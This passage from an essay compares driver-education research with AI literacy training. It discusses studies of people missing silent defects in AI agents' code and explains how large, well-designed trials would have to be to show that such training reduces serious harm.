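Drivers who had dealt with takeover requests reacted significantly faster than those who had not. Nkusi and colleagues warn that as cars improve and need less help, the remaining failures may become more dangerous. But they ran the two groups as separate studies several months apart, and the group without requests already trusted the car more before its first journey. Some of the difference in reaction times may therefore have existed from the start.

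Supervising AI agents seems similar. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete six programming tasks with an AI agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed a check, and in two it had a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence at least 4 out of 5.

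A visible failure made little difference to later detection overall, but it may have briefly made people more careful. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The difference is statistically significant, but the second figure comes from only six people. Participants also caught more silent defects in the second round (51 percent) than in the first (28 percent), after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Everyone saw these results, so practice alone may explain the improvement.

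Advanced Python programmers fixed 57 percent of the silent defects, compared with 17 percent for beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. These results are tentative because there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, but an employer might get better supervision by choosing people who know the work than by teaching everyone about AI.

The comparison with driving is also limited because a driver has seconds to react to something visible on the road, while a person supervising a coding agent may have hours but has to suspect that something is wrong with code that appears to work. Participants who fixed a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Teaching people to react quickly would not help them much in finding such defects.

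### Harm to other people and rare disasters

Drivers can injure other people, but they usually risk injury themselves, which gives them some reason to be careful. AI users often risk much less than the people affected by their work. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* describes lawyers who filed a brief with six invented cases, which also put their client's case at risk. Some harm is also hard to undo. If an agent emails the wrong person's medical records, fixing the agent does not retrieve the records.

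Average error rates can hide the worst harm. Suppose a company makes 10,000 minor AI errors a year at $100 each and, on average, one disastrous error every five years at $5 million. Each kind costs about $1 million a year. A course that reduces minor errors by 20 percent, but leads staff to take on riskier work that makes disasters 30 percent more likely, raises the expected annual cost from $2 million to $2.1 million. Even after the course, the company has about a 77 percent chance of having no disaster in a given year, in which case it would see only the drop in minor errors.

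Many organisations may also make the same mistake at once because they use the same model. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* warns that this could cause widespread disruption. Traffic has no close equivalent, since one driver misjudging a bend does not make thousands of others do the same. A trial in one company could therefore miss harm that appears only when many companies use the same system.

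### Privileges for graduates

Despite these differences, evidence from driver education can be a useful warning about how employers reward training. According to research that NHTSA cites, letting course graduates move through graduated licensing faster may increase crashes. A privilege given for completing a course can therefore do harm even if the course itself is good.

An employer could easily repeat this mistake by letting staff who pass an AI course send out work without a second review. Suppose staff use AI to prepare 10,000 payments a year, and 200 contain errors. Before the course, staff catch half of the errors and a second reviewer catches 60 percent of the rest, so 40 get through. After the course, staff catch 70 percent, but 60 errors get through because there is no second review. Uncaught errors have risen by half, even though staff are better at finding them. If the employer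 had kept the second review, only 24 errors would have got through.

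## What a trial that measured harm would need

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned people to AI literacy training or to no training and then counted the serious harm that followed. The main obstacle is that such a trial would need a very large number of participants, because serious harm is rare and a course will probably prevent only a small part of it.

### How many people

Williams and colleagues calculated how large a new trial of driver education would have to be, assuming that 20 percent of new drivers crash in their first year. Each group would need 6,200 students to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent reduction in crashes, 11,000 for a 7.5 percent reduction, and 25,000 for a 5 percent reduction. They thought 5 to 10 percent was the most anyone could realistically expect, so DeKalb's groups of about 5,400 were too small.

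A standard formula gives almost the same figures:

people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of people harmed without the course and p₂ the share harmed with it. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 to the 80 percent chance of detection. For a fall from 20 to 18 percent, the formula gives about 6,040 people in each group.

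Suppose that each year 2 percent of untrained workers make a mistake with AI that seriously harms someone. Nobody knows the true rate, and it surely varies between jobs. In the table, the last three figures for the 20 percent rate come from Williams and colleagues, and the rest come from the formula.

| Reduction to detect | People per group, 20% yearly rate | People per group, 2% yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
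| 50% | 200 | 2,300 |
| 25% | 900 | 10,800 |
| 10% | 6,200 | 73,000 |
| 7.5% | 11,000 | 132,000 |
| 5% | 25,000 | 300,000 |

A trial's precision depends mainly on how many participants are harmed, so studying a harm that is ten times rarer requires about 12 times as many participants. To detect a 10 percent reduction in harm, a trial needs roughly 2,800 harmed participants across its two groups, however long it runs.

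Even for driving, a crash rate of 20 percent may be too high. NHTSA cites an estimate by Peck that a trial would need 35,000 participants to detect a 10 percent reduction, nearly three times Williams's total of 12,400. By the formula, Peck's figure corresponds to a crash rate of about 8 percent. In Nebraska, 11 to 13 percent of teenagers crashed in their first year.

Studies of AI literacy are much smaller. Clerc and colleagues analysed 116 pupils and Fan and colleagues 274 adults, while the trials that tested AI-trained physicians with planted errors had 44 and 72 participants. If 2 percent of people suffered or caused harm each year, that would be about three people in each of Fan's groups, so even a course that prevented all harm would not produce a statistically significant result. If the European bank trial, with about 10,000 employees, counted harm, it could detect a reduction of about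 36 percent.

These figures also assume that everyone assigned to the course takes it. If only half do, a 10 percent reduction among those who attend becomes 5 percent across the whole group, and the trial needs four times as many people.

### A clinical trial with a 2 percent harm rate

One example is a trial in Kenya, although it tested access to AI rather than training. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients much as doctors do, to use medical records with or without a language model's advice. Experts judged which of 9,691 patients had suffered a treatment failure within 14 days.

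According to ReachMD, treatment failed in 2.2 percent of visits with AI and 2.0 percent without, and the difference was not significant. The ratio is 1.10, with an interval from about 0.84 to 1.45, assuming equal groups and ignoring differences between officers. That interval includes both a considerable increase in treatment failures and a useful reduction, although the NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, which supported the trial, says the tool was safe and improved clinical decisions.

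*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of 39,849 visits in the same network of clinics, found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors with AI. The two results are compatible, because even if treatment failures had also fallen by 16 percent, a trial would have needed about 28,000 patients per group to detect it reliably, nearly six times as many as this one had. Epocrates reports that detecting modest gains would take more than 100,000 patients and that future trials may have to measure steps in care instead. That would make trials affordable, but it would also bring back the problem seen in DeKalb, where performance on the road test improved but crashes did not fall.

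### Choosing what to count

The main outcome should be all serious errors in people's work, whether or not they used AI, because training changes which tasks people give to AI. The numbers below are invented.

| Per 1,000 staff in a year | No course | Course |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks done with AI | 100,000 | 140,000 |
| Tasks done without AI | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Serious errors in work with AI | 400 | 420 |
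| Serious errors in other work | 500 | 300 |
| All serious errors | 900 | 720 |

Harm per AI task fell by 25 percent, AI-related errors rose by 5 percent, and total errors fell by 20 percent. The employer cares most about total errors, but a trial that counted only AI incidents would make the course look harmful.

Researchers also need to find errors equally well in both groups. They can't rely on staff to report their own mistakes, since trained staff may recognise more of them. The table lists outcomes that depend less on self-reports.

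| Setting | Harm to count | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Law firm | Court filings that cite invented cases | Check every citation in a random sample of filings |
| Clinic | Treatment failures | Follow up every patient, with judges who don't know who was trained |
| Payments office | Money sent to the wrong account | Audit a random sample of payments |
| Bank customers | Money lost to scams | Use account records and fraud claims |

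Bank customers may be the easiest group to study at the necessary scale. A large bank could send a lesson on cloned voices to a random half of several hundred thousand customers and compare how much money each half loses. The lesson might encourage some victims to report scams they would otherwise have been too ashamed to report, so the bank would also need to look for suspicious transfers that nobody has reported.

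Audits can make a workplace trial much smaller. Suppose 5 percent of documents that reach clients contain a serious error, and the trial should be able to detect a fall to 4 percent. The formula gives about 6,700 documents per group. But some people make more errors than others, so 20 documents from one person provide less information than 20 from different people. To allow for this, researchers multiply the sample by:

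1 + (items per cluster − 1) × ρ

A cluster here is one person's documents, and ρ measures how much more alike documents are within a cluster than between clusters. With 20 documents per person and a ρ of 0.05, each group needs about 13,100 documents from 660 people. If each document takes ten minutes to check, auditing both groups takes about 4,400 hours, which is expensive but feasible.

An error in a document that reaches a client may still cause no harm, because the client could notice it or lose nothing by it. Auditors should therefore grade errors by severity, on a scale the researchers publish before the trial. No trial of this size can rule out rare disasters. If 10,000 trained people go a year without one, the true yearly rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000.

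### Logging AI use

Logs of AI use would show whether training increases exposure. They are more reliable than people's own reports of how much they use AI, but they omit use on personal accounts and phones. If a course persuades staff to move from a personal chatbot to the company's, logged use will rise even if total use does not. A short anonymous survey of both groups would help detect such a switch.

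Some driving trials measure exposure well. *In-Vehicle Feedback With or Without Parent Communication Training and Teenage Driving Behaviors* reports risky events per 1,000 miles among teenagers with traffic violations. An AI trial could likewise report serious errors per 1,000 AI tasks, but this figure should be secondary to harm per person assigned.

### People, teams or workplaces

Randomly assigning individuals requires the smallest sample, but trained people may pass on what they learn. In DeKalb, students had friends in the other groups, and Williams and colleagues suggest that some controls may have got a licence sooner because they saw friends get one. That would have hidden part of the courses' effect on licensing. AI tips probably spread even more easily between colleagues who share an office.

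If untrained staff pick up 30 percent of the benefit, a 10 percent reduction in harm looks like 7 percent, and the trial needs about twice as many people to detect it. Even with more people, the trial will still underestimate the reduction.

Assigning whole teams or workplaces reduces spillover, but colleagues share managers, clients and habits, so their outcomes are correlated and the trial needs more people. With an intracluster correlation (ρ) of 0.01, a trial that needs 73,000 people per group when assigned individually needs about 80,000 when assigned in teams of ten, or 219,000 in workplaces of 200. Teams that rarely work together are therefore a good compromise. School classes are a weaker one, because pupils from different classes talk outside lessons.

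Researchers could also measure spillover directly by training everyone in one group of workplaces, half the staff in a second group and nobody in a third. If untrained staff in the second group make fewer errors than staff in the third, they have probably learned from their trained colleagues.

### Keeping a group untrained

Many DeKalb parents wanted driver education for their children and objected when the trial withheld it. The school superintendent supported the trial anyway, partly because many students would get a good course free and the district would keep the four training centres. An employer might likewise agree to an AI trial if it could keep the audit system and train the control group afterwards.

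The EU's AI Act does not specify a course, so a European employer could probably give the control group a one-page notice about hallucination and the other group a full course. The trial would then measure what the course adds to the notice. That may be more useful to the employer than comparing the course with no training, since it has to do something anyway.

Another option is to give the control group an equally long course on something else, as the Pennsylvania trial does with car maintenance. If staff work more carefully just because somebody has paid attention to them, this should then happen in both groups. But a course on data protection, say, might itself reduce some of the mistakes staff make with AI.

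### Planted errors

A trial with planted errors needs far fewer participants because researchers know exactly how many errors there are. Suppose untrained staff catch 50 percent of the errors and the trial should detect an improvement to 60 percent. With ten planted errors per person and a ρ of 0.2, about 110 people per group are enough.

*AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard et al., 2026) describes a planned experiment that uses this approach to study how managers review documents. All participants would see the same drafts with the same errors, labelled as the work of an AI tool, a human employee or an "AI employee". The researchers planned to register 1,400 managers in human resources and finance and expected to analyse about 790. A trial of training could use the same materials but vary whether managers had taken a course.

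If 1,000 people each receive ten planted errors in live work and the employer misses one in every 1,000 of them, ten errors will reach customers. Researchers should therefore use copies of finished work or invented cases wherever they can, as in the physician trials. If they use live work, staff should agree beforehand that errors may appear at some point in the coming months, and a second person should hold every affected document until someone has corrected it. Managers should not see individual scores, or staff may reasonably regard the trial as a trap.

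Telling people about planted errors may make them more careful than usual. The warning affects both groups, but it could still hide the benefit of a course that mainly reminds people to check. A large trial should therefore measure both how many planted errors people catch and how many errors remain in their ordinary work. If training helps people catch planted errors but doesn't reduce errors in their ordinary work, catching planted errors is a poor substitute for measuring harm, and smaller trials should stop relying on it.

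### Months of follow-up

DeKalb's early advantage disappeared within a year, so an AI trial should follow people for at least 12 months and report results for several periods. It should count harm from the day people are assigned to a group, not from their first use of AI, so that it includes any harm caused by training that leads people to start sooner. Researchers should record which model people used, because a new model could change both the error rate and the usefulness of the lessons.

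A longer trial also needs fewer people if the effect of training lasts. If 4 percent of untrained people cause serious harm over two years, instead of 2 percent over one, detecting a 10 percent reduction takes about 36,000 people per group rather than 73,000. But if the effect disappears after the first year, the reduction over two years is only about 5 percent, and the trial would need roughly 147,000 per group.

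### Trials under way

The Pennsylvania trial of driving lessons is still recruiting and has no published results. The registry entry for Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Driver Education Research Study*, updated in April 2026, gives a target of 1,300 learners. Walshe and colleagues expect 800 to 1,000 of them to complete the trial. They designed it to detect a 20 percent reduction in hard braking, mainly over the first two months of licensed driving.

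This is a sensible way to get an answer from a modest number of people, but it will provide little evidence about crashes. If 6 percent of drivers crash in their first six months (about half the yearly rate in Nebraska), each group of 333 would have about 20 crashes, and the trial could reliably detect only a reduction of about 70 percent or more. Like the DeKalb trial, it is also limited to learners who already plan to get a licence.

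A larger trial, *Transportation Safety in Adolescence*, has 2,216 participants and compares usual practice with coaching for parents and an on-road assessment with feedback for teenagers. If the participants are all drivers and 12 percent of the control group crash, the trial could detect a reduction of about 30 percent in the share who crash.

The closest AI equivalent to the Pennsylvania trial is a laboratory experiment at Binghamton University in New York, described in *From Autopilot to Co-Pilot* (Keskar et al., 2026). Students learn basic economics in one of four groups. The first works without AI, and the second has ChatGPT. The third has ChatGPT and watches a ten-minute video on writing prompts and using AI to support their own thinking. The fourth gets ChatGPT, the video and a bonus for good prompts. The researchers aim to recruit 1,000 students, with 400 in the group without AI and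 200 in each of the others, but will accept about 500 if recruitment is difficult.

If students write better prompts only when offered the bonus, the video has taught them a skill that they don't otherwise bother to use, which is one explanation for driver education's failure. The researchers will use prompt logs to see how often students paste in a question unchanged, and a closed-book exam to see what they learned. With 200 students per group, they could detect a difference in exam scores as small as about 0.28 standard deviations.

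However, none of the outcomes measures whether students accept wrong answers, let alone whether anyone comes to harm. The trial also has seven main outcomes. If training had no effect and the outcomes were independent, a comparison of two groups would still have a 30 percent chance of showing a significant difference on at least one of them. The trial is due to end on 18 December 2026, and its results are not yet published.

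### Staggered roll-outs and other cheaper designs

An employer that has to train everyone can still learn something about the course's effect by training its offices in random order. Each month, it compares offices that have had the course with offices still waiting for it. Every office eventually gets the course, and the employer pays for little extra beyond collecting the data.

The random order is essential. If managers choose which offices go first, they may pick the most enthusiastic ones, or those that have just had a serious mistake. Offices with a recent mistake would probably improve anyway, because an unusually bad month tends to precede a better one. The trial also has to compare trained offices with untrained ones in the same month. If a better model halves errors midway through the year and each office is compared only with itself before its course, much of the improvement will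 look like an effect of the training.

In a staggered roll-out, a fading effect can also make training look more effective than it is. Suppose a course reduces an office's errors from 100 a month to 80, but only for six months. Office A takes it in spring and Office B in autumn. By autumn, A's errors have risen from 80 back to 100, while B's have fallen from 100 to 80. An analyst who compares the change in B's errors with the change in A's will conclude that the course prevents 40 errors a month, twice the true figure. Comparing newly trained offices only with untrained ones avoids this mistake, but no untrained offices remain at the end of the roll-out, so a staggered roll-out cannot show how long the benefit lasts after everyone has been trained.

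When a law introduces training everywhere at once, researchers can compare people the law affects with people it does not. Quebec's evaluators compared beginners aged 18 to 25 with 16- and 17-year-olds, whose requirements had not changed. Crash rates rose in both groups after the law, but training seemed to limit the rise in property-damage crashes among men and in injury crashes among women. Nobody would have predicted that pattern, so it may well be chance. Comparisons like this also fail if anything else affects the two groups differently, which is likely with AI because some occupations adopt new tools much faster than others.

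An employer could also randomly assign staff to one of two courses. This would show which course is better, but not whether either is better than no course. Random assignment would avoid a weakness of driver education studies in Virginia and Ohio. Those studies found that graduates of commercial driving schools crashed more than graduates of high school courses, but students had chosen where to learn, so the difference may have had nothing to do with the teaching.

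Large public programmes offer the best chance of enrolling enough people. If the United Kingdom delayed training by a year for a random 73,000 of the 10 million workers it plans to train, fewer than 1 percent would have to wait, and that group would be large enough to detect a 10 percent reduction in a harm that affects 2 percent of people a year. Measuring that harm would be harder and would require employers, banks or clinics to share comparable records for both groups.
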